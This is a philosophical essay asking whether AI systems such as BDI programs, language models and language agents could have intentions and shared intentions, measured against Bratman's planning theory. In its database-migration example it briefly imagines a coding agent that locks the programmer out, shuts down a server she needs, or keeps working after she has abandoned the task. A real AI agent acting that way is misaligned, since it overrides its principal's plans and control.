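# Could AI Systems Form Intentions About Shared Goals?

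## What a shared intention is, and what an architecture for one would have to do

A shared intention is the state of two or more agents that guides and coordinates what they do together, such as painting a house, singing a duet or holding a conversation. Philosophers of action have argued since the late 1980s about what that state consists of. Some explain it in terms of the participants' ordinary intentions, while others think that acting together requires something a person acting alone never has.

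The dispute matters for artificial systems because the competing answers set different requirements. If a shared intention is a certain arrangement of ordinary intentions, we can ask whether any system's internal states are arranged that way. This is a question about the system's functional architecture, meaning what causes its internal states, what they cause and how they constrain one another, regardless of what the system is made of.

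### Walking together and walking side by side

Discussions of shared intention usually start with the example of two people walking together. In *Walking Together*, Gilbert (1990) imagines that Sue Jones is walking alone along a road when Jack Smith starts walking about a foot away from her. They are not yet walking together. Each might have the goal of continuing beside the other without knowing that the other shares it. Jack is known to be reclusive, so Sue may guess that he hopes she will turn back. Gilbert thinks that something is still missing even if both goals are completely in the open. If Jack drew ahead, Sue might wish he would slow down, but she would not have the standing to rebuke him that she would have if they were out for a walk together.

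Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, describes two companions walking together down Fifth Avenue while a Stranger keeps pace alongside them, with no one bumping into anyone. Each of the three may know what the others are doing and may be doing the best he can in light of it, which is roughly a game theorist's equilibrium. This is as true of the Stranger as of the companions. He might even want to thwart one of them, and walk peaceably only because he sees no way to do it. He expects all three to get down the street, but this is not one of his ends. He does not look for means to it, and he would not reject an option because it got in the way. So accurate mutual prediction, even when it is out in the open, is not enough to distinguish companions from strangers.

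People can make identical movements whether or not they are acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes John Searle's example of people scattered about a park who run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. In a second version, a dance troupe makes the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle attributes the difference to their intentions. Some philosophers influenced by Elizabeth Anscombe doubt that the difference has to be an inner state. But if Searle is right about the role of intentions, a log of two programs finishing a job without getting in each other's way is very weak evidence that they share an intention.

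### Bratman's five building blocks

Michael Bratman's account of shared intention gives the most to test. *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, in the course notes Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, rates it the best developed and most influential account available and finds no successful objection to it in print. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) begins with planning agents, whose earlier, partly filled-in plans persist and constrain their later decisions. He then asks what two such agents would have to intend about each other to act together, and answers with five building blocks. His example is a trip to Boston, while an earlier lecture (Bratman 2014) uses two people painting a house.

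**Each intends that we act.** Each painter intends that the two of them paint the house together. If each only intended to paint and expected the other to paint too, they would be in the same position as the Stranger. Each painter's intention also includes the other's work, so a ladder missing from the other's side of the house is their problem too. "Together" has to have a thin sense here, the sense in which two people who merely happen to be on the same plane travel together. Otherwise the account would explain acting together by an intention to act together.

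This building block is not enough on its own for a shared intention. Butterfill's *Joint Action* describes two strangers on an aeroplane who find that between them they are blocking the aisle. Each intends that the two of them block it and correctly expects the other to stay put. Yet they lack the shared intention that two sisters would have if they tacitly agreed to block the aisle in revenge on some rowdy passengers behind them.

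**The intentions interlock.** Each person intends that the joint activity come about partly through the other's intention. Bratman gives a case that fails this condition. One person intends that the two of them go to San Francisco, and plans to get them there by throwing the other into the trunk of his car. He intends that they go together in what Bratman calls the "mafia sense." Even if the other person has the same plan for him, they share no intention, because neither plan depends on the other person wanting to go.

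**Each intends meshing sub-plans and mutual responsiveness.** A sub-plan is one participant's plan for how their part, or the whole activity, is to go. Sub-plans mesh when they can all be carried out together. People with interlocking intentions can still have sub-plans that clash. One traveller may rely on the other's wish to go to New York and still trick her into taking the train when she meant to drive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two painters may welcome each other's help but cannot both succeed, because one plans to paint the house green all over and the other plans to paint it purple all over.

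Sub-plans can mesh without being identical. *Collective Intentionality*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of two people washing dishes, where one cares only about the brand of detergent and the other cares only about having hot water. Their sub-plans differ but mesh. If they insist on different detergents and neither will compromise, they do not share an intention to wash the dishes.

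The refusal to compromise matters a lot in that example because Bratman requires each person to *intend* that the sub-plans mesh. He allows that they may not mesh yet, in which case the intention gives the parties something to bargain towards. The green painter and the purple painter may therefore share an intention, provided that each intends to resolve the disagreement about colour. Two painters who both happen to have bought green paint may not share one if neither would have compromised had their colours differed.

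Mutual responsiveness is the ongoing version of the same thing. Each participant adjusts plans and actions to the other's in ways that serve the joint activity. That last condition is necessary because, as Bratman remarks, two soldiers fighting to the death are also extremely responsive to each other.

**The intentions are interdependent in persistence.** Other things equal, each person keeps the intention if and only if the other does. This can happen because the trip would be no fun alone, because the activity is impossible alone, as with moving a piano, or because the two have exchanged promises.

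This block also supports the first one. The philosopher David Velleman pointed out that people can intend only what they take to be theirs to settle, and whether *we* paint the house is partly up to the other painter. Bratman replies that if each knows that the other's intention will last as long as their own, and that the two intentions together will normally get the house painted, then each can be confident of some control over the outcome through the other's intention, without taking over the other's decision. Gilbert's response to the lecture, *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, argues that a structure made of personal intentions has a stability problem unless these are intentions of some new kind, because people can cancel a personal intention whenever they like.

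**All this is out in the open.** In the 2008 version, Bratman required common knowledge, meaning that each participant knows, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The 2022 lecture requires only that the blocks be "to a large extent" open to each participant's knowledge, on the basis of evidence, which is probably easier for a machine to meet. The condition is there because people who share an intention go on to plan together how to carry it out, and they can hardly do this if neither can tell that the intention exists.

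Bratman argues that people painting a wall together need not have all of this consciously in mind, because most of the content can be tacit. A painter's conscious thought may be no more than "we're doing this", while a set of dispositions supplies the rest: keeping track of what the other is trying to do, making room for it, and reacting with something like "oh darn it!" after failing to do so. An AI system therefore does not need to contain an explicit statement of interlocking intentions, and printing such a statement is weak evidence of a shared intention if the system lacks the dispositions.

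### Why the account is functional, and what it can prove

The course notes in Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science distinguish what a shared intention does from what it could consist of. A shared intention coordinates the participants' actions and planning, and gives them a framework for bargaining over the details. Bratman offers the five blocks as one construction that would do all of this.

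His argument is roughly that a planning agent is already under pressure to find means to whatever it intends and to avoid plans that cannot all succeed. If the other traveller's participation is part of what the agent intends, those pressures apply to her participation too. Finding means then includes helping with her luggage if she needs it, and avoiding inconsistency includes dropping any option that would keep her off the plane. The same holds in the other direction, so the two coordinate because each is keeping their own plans in order. He doesn't need to assume a group mind or a special attitude reserved for acting with others.

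The account also describes the states only by what they do and how they constrain one another, without reference to neurons, so it makes sense to compare it with a computer program. Bratman is writing about people, though. Extending the account to machines requires the premise that any state playing the full role of an intention, among other states playing theirs, is an intention, and he does not argue for that premise in the lecture. In Bratman's version, norms of consistency and coherence guide planning agents, so a program with intentions would need a way to detect and respond to conflicts among its plans.

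Bratman claims that the five blocks, when they work properly, are enough for a shared intention, but not that every shared intention has them. According to the same course notes, he made both claims in 1992 and kept only the first in 1997, noting that there might be more than one way to realise a shared intention. He calls this a "strategy of sufficiency". If his account is right, a system and its partner share an intention when they have every block and the blocks work properly. A missing block doesn't settle the question, because some other mechanism may serve the same function. The next step is to check against the job description whether anything else in the system coordinates action and planning with the partner and frames the bargaining when they disagree.

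Some blocks may also matter less than others. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* (Ludwig, 2015) points out that a sufficient set of conditions stays sufficient if we add that everyone must wear an orange hat. Ludwig suspects that persistence interdependence and common knowledge are also unnecessary, although, unlike the hats, they help keep the other intentions stable. Suppose the members of a group have a great deal at stake and form interlocking intentions, while seriously doubting that the others will stick to theirs. If they succeed, it would be odd to deny that they did it together intentionally.

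Ludwig also doubts that sub-plans must mesh perfectly. In his example, Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, working clockwise from opposite sides, but they misunderstand each other about where Jake will start. They still paint the house together, although their sub-plans never quite fit. Ludwig presents these points as adjustments to the model, and they are convincing as adjustments. Lacking full common knowledge should therefore count less against a system than having a plan that takes no account of its partner's intention.

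An argument against sufficiency would be more serious, because it would undermine the positive verdicts. Butterfill sketches a case in which one person intends that the two of them do one thing and the other intends that they do something different, with meshing sub-plans and common knowledge as before. As sketched, the case doesn't satisfy the first block, which requires both people to intend the same activity, so it would need further argument to count as a counterexample.

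### Two rival views

Searle and Gilbert both think that Bratman is wrong to build shared intentions out of individual ones. In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (2010, first published in 1990), Searle holds that "we intend" expresses a primitive state that no collection of "I intend" states can add up to, and that this state depends on a Background of capacities that do not represent anything. On his view, a we-intention is in one individual's mind, so a person could have one while hallucinating the partner.

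Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, treats joint commitment as the essential part of acting together. Two people act together when each acts in light of a joint commitment to endorse a goal "as a body". Neither can cancel the commitment alone. It creates obligations between them, and it can hold even when both privately hope to get out of the activity.

An artificial system could therefore have all five of Bratman's blocks and still fall short by Searle's standard or by Gilbert's.

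### The candidate systems, and a database to move

Five kinds of system are worth testing against the blocks:

- a bare language model, which is a neural network that learns to predict text and that developers usually train further to follow instructions, here without tools or any lasting memory;
- a language agent, which runs such a model in a loop with tools, memory and stored instructions so that it can act over many steps;
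- a team of language agents that divide up a job and send each other messages;
- a hand-built planning program, in particular a BDI program, which has separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, and rules for when it reconsiders its intentions;
- a person paired with an AI system.

Where one would look for an intention depends on the system. The designers of a BDI program give its intentions a separate store, which anyone can open and read. A language agent's plan might be in a text file, in the model's internal activity, or in some mixture of the two that is hard to separate. When a human is paired with an AI system, the human can supply only half of the structure a shared intention needs. The person may intend that a job get done partly through the AI system's intention, but the person's intention can succeed only if the AI system has one too.

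One example can illustrate all five blocks. A programmer and an AI coding agent (a language agent that writes and runs software) have to move a shop's database to a new server by Friday. The programmer plans to keep the old server running until Friday as a fallback. The agent's task list includes switching off the old server on Wednesday to save the cost of running two. If an entry on a task list counts as a sub-plan, which is in doubt, these sub-plans do not mesh.

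| Building block | What the coding agent would need | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that we act | A lasting plan that the two of them move the database, the programmer's part included | It completes its own steps and ignores one of hers that has stalled |
| Interlocking intentions | A partner model, meaning an internal representation of what the programmer believes, wants and plans, and a plan of its own that relies on her intention | It locks her out of the system and does the whole move alone |
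| Meshing sub-plans and mutual responsiveness | Some way of comparing the two sub-plans, and a tendency to repair a clash | It finds out that she needs the old server until Friday and switches it off on Wednesday anyway |
| Persistence interdependence | A plan that lasts while hers does and lapses when she drops hers | It goes on copying data after she has abandoned the move |
| Out in the open | Evidence of each one's intentions that the other can get at | The Wednesday step sits in a file that she never sees |

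As with the two colours of paint, the programmer and the agent may share an intention even though their plans for the server clash. It depends on what each would do about the clash. Suppose the agent comes across the programmer's notes, sees that the old server has to stay up, moves its own step to Friday and tells her. We would expect this behaviour from the third block. Now suppose she instead orders the agent to leave the server on until Friday, and it complies. The result is the same, but a tool that follows the latest instruction and represents nothing of her plan would have produced it too. To distinguish such a tool from an agent that responds to her plan, a tester would have to change the plan without giving the agent a new order, leave the evidence where the agent can find it, and see whether the agent's plan changes as well.

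## Intentions as lasting plans, and programs built to have them

All five of Bratman's building blocks presuppose that each participant can have intentions of their own, so a system that cannot have its own intentions would lack all five. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats an intention as an element of a partial plan and explains it by the roles it plays in later reasoning. Since the 1980s, researchers have built programs with states meant to play the same roles.

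### What an intention does between the decision and the act

Suppose the coding agent decides on Monday to copy the customer records on Tuesday night. If this decision is an intention, the agent treats the timing as settled and stops comparing Tuesday with other nights. It still has the intention on Tuesday afternoon, without having worked out again that Tuesday was best, and will give it up only if something happens that justifies reconsidering. The agent now has to find enough disk space and a way to stop customers from changing the records during the copy. It also no longer considers proposals that conflict with the copy, such as restarting the network on Tuesday night, even if they would have looked attractive on Monday.

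Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, summarizes this by saying that partial plans settle practical questions about the future, raise questions about how to carry them out, filter the possible answers and guide action. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, add that an agent can normally reason further on the assumption that it will do what it plans. For instance, the coding agent can schedule a check of the copied records for Wednesday morning because it expects the copy to exist by then.

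Plans usually start with gaps, since agents know too little about the future for detailed plans to be worth making. In an example from the same paper, someone plans to buy a book but has not decided how to pay for it. She can also plan to spend all her cash at lunch, but the two plans conflict once she forms an intention to pay for the book in cash.

A desire constrains an agent much less than an intention does. The coding agent may want both to save the cost of a second server and to have the safety of a fallback, and it isn't at fault if it can't have both. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) accordingly lets a system have many desires at once, some of them incompatible. But intending both to switch the old server off on Wednesday and to keep it running until Friday would be a fault that the agent needs to repair.

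Intending to do something is also different from predicting that it will happen. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, discuss a person who intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt. She does not intend the pain, since she isn't looking for ways to bring it about and can accept an injection without disrupting any of her plans. So a program's accurate forecast of its own next steps is not by itself evidence of an intention, because the forecast may not constrain what the program does.

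### A control loop with a store for intentions

Bratman and his two co-authors, who worked on artificial intelligence at SRI International, started from the fact that thinking takes time and the world changes in the meantime. Decision theory described an agent that picks the best available action at every instant, which no real agent has time to compute. Most planning programs of the period were designed as if the world would not change while they planned. In the 1988 design, an agent uses its existing plans to reduce how much more it has to think.

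The design has stores for beliefs, desires and adopted plans, along with a library of recipes. A recipe is only a belief about which actions would produce which effects, and it becomes part of an intention when the agent adopts it. Two components propose options. The means-end reasoner looks for ways to fill gaps in existing plans, while the opportunity analyser reacts to changes in the world. A compatibility filter then removes options that clash with existing plans. A filter override runs alongside it and encodes the conditions under which a clashing option is considered anyway. Deliberation weighs the remaining options and produces new intentions.

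The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it saves nothing. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it might check only whether two actions overlap in time and place, which a computer can often do quickly. They accept that a fast filter may be "leaky", letting some clashing options through, or "clogged", blocking some options that would have been fine.

Rao and Georgeff later gave a separate argument for storing intentions. If a system recalculates the best course of action after every change, it may spend its time calculating while the world moves on. If it runs each chosen course to the end regardless, it may carry on long after the course has stopped making sense. To steer between these, the system has to remember what it chose, and they call this remembered choice its intentions. They also wrote out the loop that such a system would run. With the 1988 filter added,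 one cycle of a coding agent built on these lines might go like this:

1. Update beliefs. The program reads new events from a queue, including a note in which the programmer asks for the old server to stay up until Friday.
2. Generate options. The means-end reasoner proposes two ways of copying the records. Because of the note, the opportunity analyser proposes extending the old server's lease.
3. Filter the options against current intentions. One way of copying would collide with a backup that the program already intends to run, so the filter removes it. Extending the lease clashes with the intention to switch off the server on Wednesday, but requests from the programmer trigger the override, so this option survives.
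4. Deliberate and commit. The program weighs the surviving options and puts the chosen ones in the intention store. Here it replaces the Wednesday switch-off with one on Friday.
5. Act. If some intention calls for a basic action now, the program performs it.
6. Drop or keep. The program removes intentions that it believes are fulfilled or impossible. The others stay for the next cycle, unless an override condition reopens them.

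The Friday entry in this program plays the roles Bratman assigns to an intention. It stays in place from cycle to cycle, prompts a search for means, and screens out competing options. If someone deleted it, the program would stop preparing for a Friday switch-off and start admitting options the entry had blocked.

The ideal form of the loop cannot run because it requires reasoning procedures that are not computable, so working systems simplify it. The Procedural Reasoning System and its successor dMARS store only beliefs about the current state of the world, choose from ready-made plans, and represent each intention as a stack of partly executed plans. Rao and Georgeff describe an air-traffic system called OASIS, which in 1995 was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data and ran up to seventy or eighty agents at a time. One agent worked out the order in which aircraft should land and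 kept to it until it believed that all of them had landed, or no longer believed that the next aircraft could make its assigned time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still arrive on schedule, the agent did not recalculate.

Being guided by a norm of consistency may take more than a working filter. A BDI program keeps its plans consistent because its designers found that useful. In the 2017 paper, Bratman argues that usefulness does not fully explain why such norms have force for a planning agent in a particular case, and he looks for the rest in what it takes for the agent to govern itself. The program's loop reproduces the effects of the norms, which is mainly what a functional account of intention needs, but this doesn't show that the program governs itself in his sense.

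### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

How long should an intention last? Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a formal answer in 1990. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, specify the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate their definition of a persistent goal. Let x be the agent and φ the condition it wants to bring about, such as the database being on the new server. BEL stands for belief and GOAL for what the agent has chosen, which Creel and colleagues write as CHOOSE. LATER φ means that φ is false now but will be true at some point, and □¬φ means that φ will never be true. BEFORE(a, b) means that a comes true before b does, if b ever does. The agent then has φ as a persistent goal, written P-GOAL(x, φ), when three conditions hold together:

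- BEL(x, ¬φ): the agent believes that the database is not on the new server yet.
- GOAL(x, LATER φ): it has chosen a future in which the database gets there.
- BEFORE(BEL(x, φ) ∨ BEL(x, □¬φ), ¬GOAL(x, LATER φ)): it will not give up this choice before coming to believe either that the database has arrived or that it never will.

Cohen and Levesque then define an intention to act as a persistent goal to have done the action right after believing one was about to do it.

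An agent that can drop a goal only for these two reasons is very stubborn. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses a slightly different version, in which the agent may also drop the goal if it comes to believe that some further condition q is false. If q is "the programmer still intends that we move the database", the agent's goal depends on her intention. This is close to the agent's half of Bratman's persistence interdependence, but not all of it, because the definition allows the agent to drop the goal when it believes q is false but does not require it to. A coding agent that kept copying data after the programmer had abandoned the move would still satisfy the definition.

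In their 1991 paper, Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic state instead of defining it in terms of beliefs and goals, which lets them vary the rule for when an agent drops an intention. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also gives up once it stops believing success is possible, as the landing-order agent at Sydney did. An *open-minded* agent gives up when the intended result is no longer one of its goals. Only the open-minded agent would be a tolerable partner for someone who might change her mind, and only if her change of mind altered the agent's goals.

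Creel and colleagues try to repair several faults that Munindar Singh found in Cohen and Levesque's theory. One is that, under the theory, an agent can never intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the goal is not yet achieved, and the agent has just achieved it. Creel and colleagues reply that an agent intends an action together with its expected outcome. A lumberjack can intend one chop after another because each is meant to deepen the cut. Singh also objected that an agent with several intentions would have to know in advance exactly how to interleave their steps. In response, Creel and colleagues separate a weaker kind of intention, which needs no complete plan, from the kind an agent has when it is about to act.

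The most important objection here concerns a theorem linking persistent goals to results. Suppose an agent adopts a persistent goal for something unlikely, is never wrong about whether it has happened, and never comes to believe that it is impossible. The theorem implies that it will happen, even if the agent does nothing about it. Rao and Georgeff noticed a similar weakness in some of their own theorems, which hold whether or not the agent acts intentionally, and they proved another theorem for agents that do only what they intend.

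Creel and colleagues add an assumption to rule out endless procrastination, but the problem suggests that a persistent goal mainly captures the persistence of an intention. Cohen and Levesque present their formalism as an analysis of all three roles that Bratman gave to intentions. Even so, a system could meet the definition of a persistent goal without any mechanism, like the one in the BDI loop, for looking for ways to achieve it.

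### Bold and cautious agents

The definitions don't specify how often an agent should check whether its plan is still a good one. Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when it reconsiders an intention because a conflicting option comes up, and *bold* when it carries on without reconsidering. They illustrate the difference with Rosie, a robot that has to fix a faulty video display. Rosie assumes that the picture tube has burnt out and brings a new one.

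| What the robot finds | What it does | Whether this pays |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast control is off | Reconsiders and turns up the contrast | Yes, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, because the deliberation costs more than it gains |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, then replaces it as planned | No, because the deliberation changes nothing |
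| There is a spare tube on site, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | Carries on | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would get in the way of important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case the robot fits the worse tube and would have chosen the other if it had thought about it. Bratman and colleagues do not count this against its design, because the effort of thinking about it would have outweighed the benefit of the better tube. They also argue that no design can avoid every mistake. Making the override more sensitive wastes more of the robot's time on deliberation, while making it less sensitive causes the robot to miss more good opportunities. An agent that deliberated in exactly the cases where it ought to change its plan would not need to deliberate, because it could simply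 change the plan.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured this trade-off in 1991 using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores by reaching them in time. Planning a route also takes time. Their bold agents finished the current plan before making another, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and recorded the share of the available score each agent collected. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time on reconsideration that made no difference. Cautious agents did better when it changed fast, because they noticed when a plan had become pointless or a better target had appeared.

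Rao and Georgeff cite these experiments in support of limited reconsideration, provided the agent can spot significant changes instantly. The benefit of boldness in Tileworld also depends on how long planning takes. The faster an agent can plan, the less it gains by sticking to an old plan. An agent in Tileworld also has no partner who might be relying on it to do what it said.

### The challenge from reinforcement learning

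*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, disputes two claims it attributes to Bratman about how planning and intending are related. One is that an intention comes before planning and concludes deliberation. The other is that forming an intention switches the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means.

The criticism draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the value of actions by comparing their outcomes with what it expected. In the model-based version, the agent also learns how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It can then use this model to simulate sequences of actions and predict their likely outcomes without performing them. The abstract's thesis is that planning simply is this kind of simulation.

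The supporting evidence comes from tasks with more than one stage, where the first choice affects the probability of different options coming up next. In experiments, first choices often reflect both these probabilities and the rewards available at the second stage, as one would expect if the agent were simulating what comes next. An agent that only repeated previously rewarded choices would ignore the probabilities.

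On this view, deliberating and planning are a single process, so an intention can form no earlier than the plan. The agent also chooses means and ends together. For example, it works out whether getting a drink is worthwhile by simulating ways of getting one, possibly down to the angle of its arm.

This is a good objection to any theory on which agents settle their ends before they consider the means. People often find out whether they want to go to Boston by looking up the fares. But the 1988 design doesn't follow that order. Its deliberation process weighs options that the means-end reasoner has already proposed. Each new intention settles one question, which the override can reopen, and raises others that may also need deliberation.

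What an agent does after the simulation matters more. Suppose the coding agent simulates the whole week on Monday and finds that Tuesday is the best night for the copy. On Tuesday afternoon it could look up this result and treat it as settled while it works out the details. It would then have a lasting state that requires it to find means and rules out other options, which is what Bratman means by an intention, even though it chose the means and the end together. If it instead discarded the result and ran the whole simulation again, it would have no such state. We can't learn from the multi-stage tasks whether agents generally keep their plans or recompute them, because a plan that covers only a couple of choices has hardly any time to persist.

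Reinforcement learning has its own way of storing the result, the "options" mentioned in the abstract. An option is a bundle of fine-grained actions that the simulation can treat as one. In the standard formulation, it has a rule for when it can start and a rule for when it stops, and an agent usually follows it until the stopping rule applies. This is much like a BDI plan with a trigger and a condition for dropping it. But an option does not by itself keep the agent from adopting incompatible plans for later, so a designer would have to add a filter.

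An agent that could plan instantly and without using any resources might not need stored plans when acting alone. Bratman and colleagues more or less concede this when they allow that the decision-theoretic picture may be plausible for an idealised agent with unlimited resources. Acting with a partner is different because the partner may rely on the agent's earlier choices. If two ways of copying the records are equally good, an agent that starts afresh every time may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, after the programmer has arranged her own work around the first. The agent could count the disruption to her work as a reason not to switch, but she would have had no reason to arrange her work that way unless she expected Monday's choice to last.

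We could test for a plan state by taking two copies of an agent with the same model of the world and the same values, and letting only one of them choose Tuesday in advance. If the two then consider different options, the earlier choice has left a state in that agent that functions as an intention. The critique changes the account of how plan states form, but it doesn't rule them out unless its defenders also hold that agents keep nothing of what they have worked out.

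### Adding language models to the loop

According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025), most classic BDI programs select from sequences of actions fixed in advance rather than working out their own plans. If the new server fails in a way that none of these sequences covers, such a program cannot propose a way to proceed.

A language model can suggest a plan for almost any situation described to it, but it is hard to update permanently. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model that Google has a new chief executive. The model can use the fact for the rest of the session, but the next user will get the old answer, and changing the model itself requires expensive retraining. In an explicit store, the fact can be updated with an edit, and developers can check later what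 the store contains. The same advantage applies to a decision that has to last beyond one session.

Agiollo and Omicini report that researchers now produce dozens of new frameworks a year that build machine learning into BDI agents. They classify this work by whether the learned component handles beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. They support a proposal by Ricci and colleagues to keep the BDI cycle but use generative models at key steps, including managing intentions. In the database example, a language model could turn the programmer's casual note into an entry in the belief store and propose steps that nobody had written in advance. The intention store would hold the chosen step from one cycle to the next. Agiollo and Omicini expect such combinations to improve decisions and flexibility, but these are general reasons for building them, not measurements of how much the intention store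 contributes.

Ricci and colleagues also warn of "eliminativism", in which developers stop using notions such as belief and intention because a learned model seems to make them unnecessary. Agiollo and Omicini worry mainly about the effect on software engineering. But an agent might have intentions without a store labelled "intentions", since Rao and Georgeff allowed that a system described in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not have a separate data structure for each. A store with that label is also weak evidence of intentions if the language model can ignore or rewrite the entries at any time.

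The compatibility filter may be the hardest part to carry over. The 1988 design could check quickly for overlaps because its plans were formal objects with times and places attached. If the entries are English sentences, the program has to interpret them to detect that "switch off the old server on Wednesday" conflicts with "she wants a fallback until Friday", and the obvious component for this is the language model itself. The model would then be checking its own proposals against the plans meant to constrain them. If it passed a proposal that conflicted with those plans, the agent could abandon a commitment without the program ever running a step to reconsider it.

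## Whether language models and the agents built on them have such plans

If a language model has plans, they must be somewhere in its internal activity, the long lists of numbers that the network computes for each piece of text. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has asked whether any of this activity behaves like an intention. His paper "Intention-like representations in language models?" compares two kinds of internal state that other researchers had already found with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. He calls the result mixed in his abstract (PhilPeople, *Iwan Williams*) and explains why in an interview (AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *#26 Iwan Williams*).

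The first of his five marks is *directive function*. A belief that there is beer in the fridge is supposed to match what is in the fridge, whereas an intention to put beer there is supposed to change it. The second is *distance in time*, which can range from clicking your fingers now to retiring in thirty years. The third is *abstraction*, since someone can intend to get a well-paid job without deciding which job. The last two come mostly from Bratman: *commitment*, which is settling on an option and sticking to it, and a *role in planning*, which is prompting a search for ways to carry out the intention and ruling out options that conflict with it.

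Williams does not offer the five features as a definition. He thinks a state can have some of them and lack others, or have them to different degrees. If so, there may be no clear yes or no answer to whether a system has intentions.

### Two candidates inside the network

If you give a language model the words "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", it will usually continue with "down" without being told that the task is to find opposites. Eric Todd and colleagues studied how the model carries the rule over from the examples to the new word. They ran it on prompts like this one and on prompts with shuffled answers, where the examples no longer followed any rule. Then they copied the average activity of one component at a time from the unshuffled runs into the shuffled ones, and noted which components restored the right answer. Adding up the output of those few components gives a list of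 numbers, which they call a function vector. There is one for opposites, another for translating English into Spanish and another for naming a country's capital.

The researchers gave the model the single word "common", with no examples, and added the opposites vector to its activity while it processed the word. The model answered "rare", so adding the vector is enough to make the model perform the task.

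In Williams's other case, Anthropic researchers studied in 2025 how the company's model Claude writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could do this by improvising word by word and looking for a rhyme at the end, or by choosing the last word first and writing towards it.

To find out, the researchers broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each represent something recognisable, and traced how they influence one another. Most features in earlier work responded to something in the input, such as a positive tone, but the researchers also found *output features*, which push the model towards a particular output. One for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed it, the model ended the second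 line with "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for the unrelated word "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". The words leading up to the ending also changed, which is hard to explain if the model was only improvising.

### How the candidates do on the five marks

**Directive function.** Both candidates steer what the model produces, which counts in their favour. Williams sees two complications, one of which concerns the meaning of "function". A heart has the function of pumping blood partly because hearts evolved to pump blood, and some philosophers require the same kind of history for the functions of mental states. A model trained only to predict the next word of existing text doesn't write anything during training, so a state that now steers its writing might be a side effect of one that helped it predict. Further training on text the model itself generates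 could supply the missing history. Williams therefore thinks some models may have directive functions with this kind of history, while others have them only in the sense that their states cause what they write.

This matters less for Bratman's functional account. Williams's other complication is a bigger problem for it. A model reads the whole prompt before it starts to write, and a function vector that is active during the reading is not yet producing anything, so it may only be describing the text. The same vector might later direct what the model writes.

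Williams considers the case for both distance and abstraction fairly strong, but questions how far each extends. The "rabbit" feature is active seven words before the word itself. A function vector is quite abstract, since the one for opposites works for any word that has an opposite. But seven words is much less than the gap between deciding on Monday to copy a database and copying it on Tuesday night. A model can draw on the states it computed for earlier words, but only until the conversation ends.

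The couplet provides good evidence of a role in planning. The "rabbit" feature shapes the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The researchers also traced a link from a general feature for producing a rhyme with "it" to features for particular rhyming words. Williams compares this to an end prompting a search for means. Function vectors offer much less evidence, because the researchers who found them weren't looking for relations between one such state and another.

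**Commitment** is where Williams thinks both candidates resemble intentions least. At the end of the first line, features for "habit" and "grab it" are active alongside "rabbit", and all of them influence the words that follow. At each step, the model produces probabilities for the next word, and the program running it draws a word at random according to them. Williams imagines ten runs in which seven end with "rabbit" and the others end differently. The model makes one ending more likely without committing to it. Williams allows that researchers may yet find a state that commits the model to one ending. But he suspects the problem is more fundamental, because these networks always have many features active at once and a strong tendency is enough for their tasks.

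The random draw may not be the problem. A traveller who tosses a coin between two equally good hotels and books the winner has an intention from then on. For that, she needs something that remains after the toss and settles the question. In the couplet, the words already on the page partly do this. Once the model has written "His hunger was like a starving", the word "habit" barely fits any more, and the model processes those words again before choosing the next one. So the choice is partly settled, but in the text rather than in the features that Williams examines.

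The other half of commitment, resistance to reconsideration, is mostly untested. A model writing a seven-word line has little occasion to reconsider its planned rhyme. Researchers could test this by offering the model a slightly better rhyme halfway through the line and seeing whether it keeps the original.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods which match features or circuits to everyday mental categories are too fragile to show whether a model has beliefs, desires or intentions, and that such work should rest on behaviour. This objection applies less to the couplet experiment than to most, because the researchers changed the feature and observed what the model wrote. Even so, the label "plan" depends on what the feature does across many poems, and a researcher could not infer it from the model's internal values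 alone. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine the two kinds of evidence separately, first a model's internal representations and then its dispositions to act.

### A causal test that uses only behaviour

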